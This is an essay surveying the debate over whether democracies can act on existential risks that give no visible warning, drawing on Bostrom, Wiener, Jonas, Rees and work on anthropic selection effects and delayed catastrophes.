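# Whether democracies can act on existential risks that give no visible warning

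## Existential risks and why experience cannot teach about them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples include a very large asteroid impact, all-out nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and badly designed artificial intelligence. No existential catastrophe has happened, and several of these risks involve technologies that are new or do not exist yet. A government that wants to reduce them therefore has to act on arguments and forecasts, before people can see any harm. Political theorists and political scientists disagree about whether democracies can do this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, suspected they would find it hard.

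In this debate, a democracy is a system of government in which every adult citizen has one equal vote and voters can remove the people in power through competitive elections. Porter and Gibbons's *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* uses roughly the first half of that definition, equal and universal suffrage. The requirement of competition matters because some states let every adult vote but don't allow the opposition to win. Independent courts, a free press and expert agencies often accompany elections, but they are separate, and a claim about one of them need not hold for the others.

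### What counts as existential

On Bostrom's definition, a risk is existential if the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He gets there by sorting risks on two scales. Scope is the size of the group at risk, from one person up to the whole of humanity and its successors. Intensity is how badly the group would fare. People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least find ways of coping with it; a terminal harm kills them or cripples their lives for good. The two scales give six boxes, which Bostrom fills as follows:

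| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Some very bad events fall outside the last box. Bostrom counts a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover from either. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities it hit, but not for the species. A repressive world government that nobody could ever overthrow would count as an existential risk, even if billions of people lived under it. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) later added future generations to the grid's scale of scope, so that an existential risk became one that would crush the prospects of all or almost all of them.

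The word "potential" is contentious. *Democratising Risk* describes Bostrom's definitions as "techno-utopian", meaning that they rest on a particular vision of the long-term future and a duty to bring it about. This is a fair criticism of the second half of the definition, but it does not apply to the first half, extinction, which is enough on its own to raise the political problem.

A risk can count as existential even if people later learn that there was no danger. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. Nobody could have settled that worry by setting off a bomb and watching what happened.

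### Why trial and error fails

Societies have learned to handle most dangers by living through them. Bostrom's examples include earthquakes, smallpox, influenza, Chernobyl and the two world wars. All of these killed people, some on an enormous scale, but they left survivors who could work out what had gone wrong and change a building code or develop a vaccine. Seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work for an existential catastrophe, which leaves either no survivors or survivors who have permanently lost the means to put things right.

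Bostrom concludes that protection against existential risks has to be proactive: people must foresee dangers that have never occurred and be willing to bear the costs of prevention in advance. He adds that people may not take these risks seriously enough simply because nobody has ever witnessed such a disaster.

The same gap affects any comparison between political systems. Porter and Gibbons point out that nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe and then check which system coped best. Researchers can only study how well each system promotes informed, rational and long-term decisions in general, and infer how it would cope. Porter and Gibbons concede that this indirect method can hardly be definitive.

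### The selection effect

The survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years is not reliable evidence that catastrophes large enough to end humanity are rare. Such a catastrophe would have left nobody to consider the question, so anyone who considers it will find that humanity has survived, however likely a catastrophe was.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculated how much survivors' records can understate a risk. In their example, a gigantic volcanic eruption has a 1 in 2 chance of occurring in a given stretch of the past, and humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving it. Out of 200 planets like Earth, 100 would have no eruption, and all of those would still have people. The other 100 would have an eruption, and people would survive on only 10 of them. That leaves 110 inhabited planets, 10 of which have an eruption in their past. The survivors' records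 would therefore suggest a risk of 1 in 11 when the true risk was 1 in 2, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5.

More generally, if P is the true chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors who find one in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose a catastrophe has a true chance P of happening, and humanity has a chance Q of surviving it. The true chance is then (1 − P + PQ) / Q times the frequency that survivors would find in their historical record, and this factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If the catastrophe kills everyone, no observer finds one in the record, whether the true chance is one in a million or nine in ten. Ćirković and colleagues infer that historical frequencies deserve no confidence as a guide to events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

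Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the inference. The calculation takes the observers' survival as given, but their survival is itself evidence about how likely eruptions are. If the example covered ten periods instead of one, and the chance of an eruption were one in two each time, humanity would have a probability of about 0.25 per cent of surviving all ten. If the chance were 1 in 11, the probability would be about 43 per cent. A species that has lasted ten periods therefore has good reason to favour the lower rate.

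Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out. The probability of a history with k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is proportional to Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ. The last factor, which reflects how deadly eruptions are, does not contain P, so the best estimate of P is the observed frequency, k/n, as it would be for a series of coin tosses. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's geology from a safe distance. Her existence never depended on the Earth avoiding a fatal eruption, so she can use the observed frequency as her estimate. An Earthling with the same geological data has no relevant evidence that the Martian lacks, and should reach the same estimate.

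This reply looks right for natural dangers with a long record, but it depends on how people should treat their own existence as evidence. Theorists have not settled that question, and Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose another framework in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. Trusting the record also has some independent support. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's 200,000 years of survival to estimate that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They then tried four models of how the selection effect might distort these bounds. In the simplest, where the ability to do science arises by chance at a constant rate, the bounds moved by less than a factor of two. The distortion was severe only when they assumed that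 a species needs a very long and nearly fixed time before it can study its own past, which they found implausible.

None of this helps with dangers that earlier humans did not face. Two hundred thousand years without extinction by volcano is no evidence about engineered viruses, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues explicitly offer no guarantee for man-made risks. *Extinction of the human species*, a literature review, likewise finds that extinction from external natural threats is extremely unlikely, while man-made threats are far more uncertain. For man-made threats, the argument over the selection effect hardly matters, because there is no long record that the effect could distort.

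### Three ways to lack a warning

An existential catastrophe could be unprecedented and still give visible warning. A government needs to see a sign of danger while people can still prevent the catastrophe. It may not get one because the danger strikes suddenly, because a delay hides the fact that the catastrophe is already under way, or because the danger builds up so gradually that nobody sees a disaster until it is irreversible.

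Vacuum decay is the clearest example of a catastrophe that would come without warning. Physicists have speculated that empty space might not be in its lowest energy state, and that a powerful enough particle accelerator could push one spot into a lower state. A bubble of destruction would then expand at the speed of light, and nobody could see it coming because no signal travels faster. Bostrom says that this seems impossible on the best current theories. He also mentions the reassuring argument that cosmic rays already collide at far higher energy densities than any accelerator reaches. Ćirković and colleagues call a well-known argument about the stability of the vacuum partly misleading because it ignores the selection effect that nobody would be around to report a collision that had gone wrong. However small the risk is, people can examine it only before the experiment.

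Delay is harder to reason about. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) presents an economic model of it, with the Greenland ice sheet as one example. Scientists expect the melting to accelerate dramatically beyond some temperature, but nobody knows which. The ice responds so slowly that the world may have passed that temperature in the 1970s without anybody noticing.

In the model, a planner controls some quantity, such as the stock of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or the number of people with an infection. Crossing a threshold triggers a catastrophe, but the planner does not know where the threshold is, so every new record high is an experiment. The catastrophe occurs after a delay of random length, and the planner observes only the catastrophe, never the trigger. Liski and Salanié compare this to a skater heading out over thinning ice. The first crack is the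 trigger, although a real skater might hear it, and the break is the catastrophe. Between the two, the skater can still turn back and be closer to the shore when the ice gives way.

The planner can estimate the probability that past steps have already triggered the catastrophe, given that nothing has happened so far. Liski and Salanié call this the "legacy of the past". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a burst of emissions had a 20 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, and that the catastrophe follows a crossing by fifty years on average. After ten years without a catastrophe, the legacy is still 17 per cent. After fifty it is about 8 per cent, and after a hundred about 3. "No news is good news", as they put it, but the probability falls slowly, and any further record high raises it again. So if two societies have identical emissions to date, the one that produced them faster and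 more recently has the larger legacy and is in more danger.

Earlier economic models left this uncertainty out. Some assumed that the catastrophe was already bound to happen, and others that a past without one proved the current level safe. When the catastrophe comes with a delay, the planner has to allow for both possibilities. If cutting the stock would barely reduce the damage, a larger legacy makes the optimal policy less cautious, because the planner may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. If cutting the stock would greatly reduce the damage, a large enough legacy calls for a sharp early cut, which the planner can relax as years pass without a catastrophe. The catastrophes in the model are costly and irreversible but not necessarily existential, though the information problem is the same either way.

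Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, use the term "latent risk" for a danger that many people create together without knowing it. They argue that the damage probably has to be indirect or delayed for so many people to stay unaware of it for long enough. For example, builders used asbestos widely before anyone knew it made people ill, and the world burned fossil fuels on a large scale for many decades before people understood the effect on the climate. No latent risk that has materialised so far has threatened extinction.

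When an existential risk builds up gradually, the process may be in plain view the whole time without any moment that looks like a disaster. Bostrom's example is a future in which digital minds compete and can copy themselves almost instantly. Minds that spend some of their resources on play, or on anything else unproductive, lose ground to minds that only work, until the things people now value have disappeared. This might take a very long time, but early choices could lock in the course. Bostrom thinks the only feasible way to avoid the outcome may be to keep the process from starting, which means acting when there is least to see. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* makes the related argument that existential outcomes can arise from interactions between more familiar social, cultural and natural processes, many of which would not seem to merit attention on their own.

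### Dangers that come in smaller sizes

Some existential risks have smaller versions that scientists can count. Asteroids are the clearest case, because small ones hit the Earth much more often than large ones. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least 1 km across strikes about once every half a million years, and thinks that one of 3 to 10 km would probably be needed to cause human extinction. Researchers can therefore estimate how often asteroids of that size hit from the frequency of smaller impacts. They can also search for asteroids directly, and Ćirković and colleagues note that such searches now matter more than craters for estimating the hazard. Asteroids still in orbit have not killed anyone, so counting them largely avoids the selection effect. A search can also give warning, and people would have a good chance of diverting an asteroid that they detected early enough.

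Extrapolating from small events to a large one works only if the large event is a bigger version of the small ones. Large asteroid impacts differ from small ones mostly in mass and speed. For a technology that nobody has built yet, it is much less clear which smaller events, if any, should be counted.

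## Bostrom's argument that democracies need to see the stakes first

Bostrom's remark about democracies is one sentence near the end of his 2002 paper, in a passage about when a country may attack another to stop it from developing a dangerous technology. He argues that reducing existential risks takes international cooperation, which may fail. If most countries outlawed a destructive form of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms), a few less scrupulous countries could still develop it. Paying them to join a treaty might not work either, because each would have a reason to hold out for more. He concludes that a powerful state or coalition should keep the option of acting alone and by force as a last resort.

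### The nanotechnology example

Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a huge range of objects to atomic precision from a design, some chemicals and a supply of energy. It could be used to make replicators, bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves. Replicators loose in the environment could eat the biosphere. In his scenario, experts can already predict that replicators will be much easier to build than any reliable defence against them, and plans for them may already be on the internet. All but the last few stages of the research behind the assembler are also public, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers too.

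On these assumptions, he expects the technology to reach hostile governments, hate groups and perhaps eventually lone individuals, and one of these would sooner or later release a replicator. The only option left is to stop assemblers from spreading until a reliable defence exists. Countries would have to accept thorough monitoring and temporary limits on the use of assemblers, though not necessarily a complete ban. Bostrom hopes most would join willingly. The rest would face pressure to join, then force or the threat of it if persuasion failed.

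Bostrom defends the use of force by treating a country's decision to press ahead without adequate regulation as an act of aggression, even if that country has attacked nobody. In his view, that decision endangers the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions would. The intervening states should use only as much force as they need to reduce the threat to an acceptable level. They might also owe compensation to the people of the country they attack, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility for their leaders' decision.

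Bostrom simplifies here by assuming that experts can tell in advance that attack will be easier than defence, and that the states that intervene are right about what the other country is doing. Governments can be wrong about that, as the United States and its allies were when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have.

### The argument in premises

Bostrom hopes that nobody will ever have to use force in this way, but he thinks it especially important that people recognise the moral issues ahead of time. His reason is that democracies "will find it difficult to act decisively" before a "visible demonstration of what is at stake" unless they have some public support. Waiting for the demonstration is out of the question, "because it might itself be the end". The argument can be set out like this:

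1. Governments can prevent some existential catastrophes only by acting decisively before any visible demonstration of the danger.
2. Waiting for a demonstration is unacceptable, because it might be the catastrophe itself.
3. Without some public support, a democracy will find it difficult to act decisively before a demonstration.
4. Before a demonstration, the public will not support decisive action unless people already understand the case for it.
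5. It is therefore important to spread that understanding before the danger arrives.

Bostrom doesn't state the fourth step, but his argument depends on it, because if the public would support prevention anyway, nobody would have to prepare people for it.

Bostrom says it is "difficult", but not impossible, for a democracy to act on invisible risks, and only where public support is missing. His remedy is to persuade citizens in advance. Elsewhere in the paper he recommends raising public awareness to allow constructive political debate about countermeasures, and he lists traditions that help democracies prosper among the things worth promoting in almost any scenario. The passage does not compare democracies with dictatorships. Anyone using it as an argument against democracy would also need to show that some other system would do better, which Bostrom does not do.

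The argument's strength also depends on the kind of action required. Bostrom is talking about a military attack on a country that has not attacked anyone, which is about the hardest thing to persuade voters to accept on the strength of a forecast. But he also says that governments could counter some of the lesser existential risks fairly cheaply, for example by giving more money to the organisations that map asteroids, or by appointing a public watchdog to commission reviews of hazardous physics experiments. A democracy could do either without most voters noticing. The argument is therefore strongest where prevention would require the public to sacrifice a great deal, whether in money, freedom or lives.

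### Why existential risks are a special case

Earlier in the paper Bostrom lists four ways in which existential risks differ from the dangers that governments are used to:

- Trial and error cannot work.
- Institutions, moral norms, public attitudes and security policies all grew out of experience with other dangers, so they may not suit these ones.
- Protection is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it, including those who did not pay, so markets may provide too little of it. Some of it requires international action, and Bostrom does not accept respect for national sovereignty as an excuse for doing nothing.
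- The harm extends to future generations, which multiplies it by a factor that depends on how heavily one discounts future benefits.

Only the points about trial and error and about inherited attitudes depend much on whether people can see the danger. A country that pays for protection receives a small share of the benefit even if the danger is obvious to everyone. In 2013 Bostrom added that even a world government would capture only a small fraction of the benefit, because most of the people who would benefit do not exist yet. So when a democracy neglects an existential risk, it is harder to tell whether the reason is that voters have seen no sign of danger or that the government would rather let other countries pay, and the two explanations call for different remedies.

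### Later versions of the argument

By 2013 Bostrom was writing about institutions in general. He says they would have to foresee new dangers, mobilise support for action against a harm that is still hypothetical, and get the precautions sufficiently right the first time. He calls this "a tall order" and thinks few institutions could do it consistently.

Bostrom also worries that institutions will try to reduce existential risk and do it badly. Leaders could exploit speculative dangers to justify self-serving aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or restrictions on civil liberties, which could easily increase existential risk. This seriously qualifies the 2002 passage, because a government that has persuaded its citizens to support preemptive force on the basis of a forecast can also misuse their support.

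Bostrom is fairly hopeful about citizens. He thinks it plausible that, after reasonable deliberation, a majority of the world's population would favour reducing existential risks, even if nobody counted the interests of future people. If so, the public lacks support for the cause mostly because people haven't thought about it. He also allows that a major catastrophe short of an existential one might increase support, though that would be the worst possible way to get people's attention. A note to his 2002 paper contains a small example. Bostrom had recommended spending more of the defence budget on counterterrorism, civil defence and disease monitoring, and American priorities shifted in that direction after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

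In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom put the idea more dramatically, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

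The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
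- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are involved.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. The hypothesis therefore covers many disasters that would not be existential. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable in this way, and stresses the downsides of relying too heavily on governance.

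Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in the 1930s and convinces the American government. The government could ban nuclear physics outside secure facilities, but it would have to close university departments without explaining why, since the explanation would reveal how to make the bomb. It could try to confiscate all the glass or all the batteries, but winning political support for that would be no easier. Bostrom thinks the government could probably muster the will "after mushroom clouds had risen over a few cities".

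Bostrom argues that the world would need much stronger preventive policing and global governance to protect itself against black balls in general. Preventive policing means that states watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, while software passes anything suspicious to human officers. Monitoring everybody would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance means a reliable way to make states cooperate even when cooperation conflicts with their vital security interests. Bostrom does not say whether either would be desirable overall, and he acknowledges the fear that such powers would lead to tyranny.

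Bostrom thinks public support for this kind of surveillance would depend on how clearly people perceived the danger. If several cities had been lost, he expects that many people would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. For dangers that come without such evidence, he writes, "the will to robust preventive action may never materialize". This is essentially the 2002 argument applied to surveillance at home, and the difficulty now extends to states of every kind.

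Timing adds to the problem, because a surveillance system would take many years to build, while protection might have to work within hours or days of a danger becoming obvious. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. But a government would still have to pay for it, and accept the risk of abuse, before anyone had seen why it was necessary. He notes that surveillance might instead spread gradually, without any shock, because it is cheap and convenient. That would avoid the problem, since a society would acquire the protection for reasons unrelated to existential risk and wouldn't need the public to support prevention as such.

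### Why people might need to see a danger first

Bostrom spends little time on the psychology. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener gives the fullest account of it in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016). He starts from the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each have an incentive to deplete it. Societies can learn from experience to overcome that problem. For example, a fishing town that has watched its catches shrink may agree on quotas. But societies don't get that experience with rare catastrophes. Wiener attributes the neglect of such risks to psychological and political causes, notably an unavailability heuristic, mass numbing and underdeterrence.

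People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, so a danger with no examples seems unlikely, an effect called the unavailability heuristic. According to *Storylines*, a paper on how to represent uncertainty about climate change, even people who have accurate figures act as though a bad event is less likely than it is if nothing like it has happened to them recently, and more likely than it is if something has. *High impact low probability events*, a research review, describes how people therefore prepare too little before a disaster and overreact after it. For example, homeowners in flood-prone areas often go without insurance, and building owners take earthquake protection less seriously than engineers do.

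Experiments on rare events complicate this account. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and his colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by trying it. Those who read the odds tended to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, and those who learned by trying chose as if they were less likely. The second result arises partly because people often don't encounter a rare outcome at all. If a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, a person has a 74 per cent chance of going thirty years without seeing one.

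People learn about existential risks almost entirely from descriptions, so the experimental evidence might lead one to expect the public to worry about them too much. One possible reason this doesn't happen is that people get descriptions and experience together, and experience influences them more. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* discusses experimental evidence that warnings can work less well on people who have already taken a risk and come to no harm. An early warning may work at first and then lose its effect as safe experiences accumulate. This may be a key reason why workplace accidents continue despite warnings and protective equipment; in 2019 a work-related injury killed an American worker every 99 minutes. Each year without an existential catastrophe is a safe experience for everybody. Risks from future technology also differ from laboratory gambles,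 because an experimenter can state the exact odds of a gamble, while experts disagree about the risks from future technology.

Mass numbing means that people's concern does not keep pace with the number of victims. Bostrom made a similar point in 2013 by quoting the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on people who would never dream of hurting a child, but who respond to a risk of extinction by saying "maybe the human species doesn't really deserve to survive". If numbing is strong, a larger potential death toll will do little to make up for the lack of a vivid example.

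Underdeterrence is a problem of incentives. Companies and officials are often careful because they expect to be sued, punished or removed from office if things go wrong. That threat has little effect if the disaster would also destroy the courts and the voters. Bostrom makes the same point about betting when he says that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because nobody could collect. Better information for the public would not fully solve this, since the people creating the risk would still escape any penalty for the worst outcome.

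Wiener therefore expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public often worries more about familiar, vivid risks. A little evidence fits this. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* mentions two studies in which a slight majority did not think humanity would go extinct, and most of those who did thought it was at least 500 years away. In an informal poll that Bostrom cites, a group of mainly academic experts on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for extinction before the end of this century. But the gap doesn't show which group is right. The experts polled had also chosen to study catastrophes, and Bostrom warns that their views may not be typical of experts more widely.

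Wiener argues that the inability to learn from experience is a stronger reason for precaution than uncertainty is. He adds that a precaution against one catastrophe can raise the risk of another, so governments need to analyse their options carefully before they act. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, which he co-wrote in 2025, applies these ideas to asteroids, space debris and other dangers in space.

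### How well the premises hold up

The claims about public support in the third and fourth premises are empirical, and political scientists and psychologists can collect evidence on them. Whether a catastrophe could come without an earlier demonstration is also a factual question, but the answer depends on the technology. The claim that waiting is unacceptable also involves a value judgement about how much people should sacrifice, and how many false alarms they should accept, to avoid a small chance of existential catastrophe.

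Bostrom's 2019 scenarios differ greatly in what people would see beforehand. The last column of this table is an inference from his descriptions.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | Could a disaster serve as a warning? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy nukes | Individuals can each destroy a city | Yes, if the state can act after the first few |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | A small team can release an agent that kills billions | No, one release is enough |
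| Safe first strike | Rival states gain by attacking first | Probably not, if the first strike starts an all-out war |
| Worse global warming | Many small actions add up to a disaster | Only if the harm shows early enough |
| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter | No |

A demonstration also does not have to be a disaster. The 2002 paper describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. The accident harmed no people, and it showed specialists what had become possible. But such a result may not count as a visible demonstration for voters, since most of them will never hear of it.

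The premise that democracies need public support looks too general. Szilard and Albert Einstein really did write to President Roosevelt about a weapon that existed only in theory. After some committee work, the American government launched the Manhattan Project and built the bomb in secret. So a democracy acted decisively on an argument, without asking the public. However, it was wartime, the government feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and the project created an existential risk instead of preventing one. Still, the case suggests that persuading a few officials can be enough when the government can keep its plans secret, which it could not do if it were closing every physics department in the country.

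Psychological research tends to support Bostrom's doubt that the public will back prevention before it has seen the danger, but most of the evidence concerns floods, accidents and gambles. Bostrom himself described the data on risk perception as ambiguous in 2002. One study he cited found that the public overestimates many common health risks, and another found that its estimates could be more or less rational. He warned against drawing conclusions about existential risks from either. He also suggested that fiction distorts people's sense of what is plausible, because a war with robots makes a better story than sudden extinction. If he is right, people can come to fear something they have never experienced, but they may fear the wrong thing.

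The argument also leaves open whether a visible demonstration would be enough. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed the whole world what nuclear weapons do, yet Bostrom notes that both superpowers then spent the Cold War accepting that nuclear annihilation could come at any time. They could have reduced the risk substantially, and saved more than ten trillion dollars, by getting rid of most of their weapons, but decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. The obstacle in this case was that neither side could rely on the other, and that remained true after everyone had seen the danger.

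Bostrom's remedy has problems. If safe experiences make people respond less to warnings, a public that learns about a danger twenty years early may have lost interest by the time it matters. Explaining the danger can also spread it. In the example of the easily made bomb, Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and everyone he tells then knows how to make the bomb. Bostrom raised a related difficulty in a footnote to his 2002 passage about democracies. He warned that publicly advocating a position on nanotechnology affects which ideas spread, making it harder to work out the best way to prepare.

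## The view that elections themselves are the obstacle

Bostrom thought democracies would struggle to act against invisible dangers without public support, and he wanted to build that support by explaining the dangers early. Porter and Gibbons suspect a more basic problem. In their view, ordinary voters have little reason to learn about existential risks or think carefully about them, and politicians who depend on those voters have little reason to make up for it. They conclude that there is some reason to stop treating democracy as something justice requires.

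### Ignorance, irrationality and short-termism

Most existential risks are distant, improbable and complex. An asteroid large enough to threaten humanity may not arrive for several million years. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of a catastrophic stellar explosion in the next century at one in a billion. Understanding the danger from an artificial intelligence with the wrong goals requires some computer science and decision theory. Each risk is easy to dismiss on its own, but Ord estimates that together they come to about 1 in 6 over the century. He attributes almost all of that to man-made dangers, which by his figures are neither very distant nor very improbable, so complexity is probably the bigger problem for voters.

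Porter and Gibbons describe three "pathologies" that make democracies bad at problems like this. One is voter ignorance. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that it is rational for most people to know little about politics, because learning takes time and a single vote almost never decides an election. Suppose a better government would be worth $10,000 to a voter who has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Her expected gain from voting well is a tenth of a cent. Decades of surveys have found that typical voters don't know basic facts about how their institutions work or what the candidates stand for. They therefore often support harmful policies, which gives politicians a reason to offer those policies.

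Voters can also be what the economist Bryan Caplan calls rationally irrational. Misjudging a trade policy or a pandemic plan does a voter almost no personal harm, unlike misjudging a used car, because the policy would have been the same whatever that voter believed. But a voter in a partisan group can lose friends by changing their mind.

Porter and Gibbons think short-termism may be the pathology that matters most. Some of it is psychological and affects every political system, since people everywhere respond more to dangers they can see. Elections add to it because a politician can win votes with benefits that people notice now and leave the harm to later generations, who cannot punish her. She may also depend on donors who want quick results.

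Their main example is Covid-19. They say that if the virus had been much deadlier, the pandemic could have become an existential catastrophe, and most democracies would have been terribly underprepared. But they say the same of most existing non-democracies, so the example is weak evidence against elections in particular.

The claim that voters are ignorant is also in some tension with the claim that elections make governments short-termist. A government can lose votes over a long-term policy only if voters notice it, so if they are as ignorant as the surveys suggest, elections should do little to discourage cheap precautions. Like Bostrom's argument, the argument from short-termism is strongest where prevention demands real sacrifices. Election data could show how often voters punish politicians for imposing them.

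### The people who cannot vote

Even well-informed and clear-headed voters might neglect the future, because most of the people with a stake in it don't exist yet. The philosopher Hans Jonas made this point in his essay *Technology and Responsibility* and again in his book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, in a passage that *Four Branches Model of Government* (Tremmel 2021) uses as an epigraph. Jonas argued that governments respect people's rights in practice because those people can make themselves heard and hold officials to account. Future people can do neither. "The non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless," he wrote, and by the time they can complain, the culprits will be gone.

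Jonas thought that modern technology had made this a moral emergency. Earlier ethicists could assume that there would always be human beings. Once human action could end humanity, ensuring its survival became a duty, more for public policy than for private conduct.

Jonas worried less about sudden catastrophes than about gradual ones. Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that Jonas expected the ordinary fear of death to do the most to prevent nuclear war. That fear does much less against slow damage from rising production, consumption and population, because the people causing the damage won't share the fate of those who suffer it. Jonas called his answer a "heuristics of fear". He argued that people have a duty to give gloomy forecasts priority over hopeful ones and to imagine such disasters vividly enough to be afraid of them, which in effect makes imagination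 a substitute for a visible demonstration.

Some theorists reply that future people can have representatives. In *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025), a court or an international organisation might accept somebody as speaking for future generations, young people might represent the unborn because they share some of their interests, or an independent expert might represent them. Future people would then have someone to speak for them, but still no power to punish anyone who ignored that person. Setälä's *The Politics of Non‐Existence* (2024) distinguishes misrepresenting the interests of future people from neglecting them. Discussion among a wide range of citizens can correct mistaken or biased ideas about what future people need. It may do less about neglect, which was Jonas's main complaint. Neglect is a problem of motivation and is most likely when helping future people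 would make present people worse off.

An existential catastrophe this century would also kill people who can vote now. If Ord's estimate is even roughly right, these voters have a strong selfish reason to want protection. If they don't demand it, the absence of the unborn from the electorate cannot be the whole explanation. Jonas's objection is stronger for dangers that take several generations to develop.

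### Jonas's tyranny and Rees's despot

If elected governments serve only present voters, a ruler who doesn't need their votes may seem preferable. In the political chapters of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas assumed that humanity was heading for a universal catastrophe and suggested that it might have to turn to a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". He thought that a communist government, once it had given up its utopian ambitions, might be better than a liberal capitalist one at getting people to accept austerity. He thought such a government might even have to deceive people for their own good, though he also hoped that the grim truth might inspire them.

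The political theorist Kerry Whiteside objected that Jonas was comparing real democracies with an idealised communism. Dinneen answers that Jonas did discuss actual communist states, and that he meant the talk of tyranny as a warning. On this reading, Jonas was trying to frighten people into choosing to consume less, so that nobody would have to force them later. The book offers some support for this, as Jonas says that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary".

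Jonas's later comments suggest that he had also taken the option seriously. In an interview with the journal Esprit, *Responsabilidad y perplejidad* (1994), he said that he had weighed the advantages of communist rule and had thought central planning was in some respects better able to protect the environment. He was very surprised when it turned out that the communist countries had polluted far more than the West, and said he still didn't really understand it. He was not confident in democracy either. He thought that with elections every four years, voters would always care more about their jobs and incomes over the next few years than about the future of the planet. He said he had no idea what would do better than democracy.

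The British astronomer Martin Rees wrote in *If I ruled the world* (2014), a short magazine column, that "only an enlightened despot could push through the measures needed". He complained that politicians put the urgent before the important and re-election before almost everything. He also said that India and the United States, the two largest democracies, kept postponing hard choices about infrastructure and the environment. His despot would spend more on insurance against future catastrophes and build up a huge public fund for infrastructure and research. He cited as a precedent the medieval princes of the church, who began cathedrals they would never see finished.

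The cathedrals are evidence that unelected rulers can be patient, but not that they care about invisible dangers. A cathedral is a visible monument to the person who paid for it, and preventing a pandemic leaves no such monument.

It isn't clear how literally Rees meant the remark. In the Nairobi Law Monthly, the writer Roman Krznaric recalls asking him in public whether he had been joking. Rees said that he was "semi-serious" and gave the example of China's long-term investment in solar power. Krznaric replied that few, if any, dictators in history have stayed benign and enlightened for long. Elsewhere Rees has sounded much more like Bostrom. He said in an interview with The Cambridge Student, *In Conversation with Lord Martin Rees*, that politicians would take up long-term threats only if more voters took them seriously, and that scientists needed people like David Attenborough and Greta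 Thunberg to amplify their message. In *Academia Europaea* (2019), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, he mentioned shareholders who want a quick payoff alongside politicians who look to the next election, which suggests that short-termism is not confined to elected governments.

Neither Jonas nor Rees explains how a country would get an enlightened despot, or what it would do if that despot stopped being enlightened. In *Risks posed by political extremism*, Dvorsky (2009) worried that politicians who lost faith in democracy's ability to handle such threats might turn to draconian measures, and he regarded totalitarianism as an existential risk in itself.

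### Rule by the informed, or by lot

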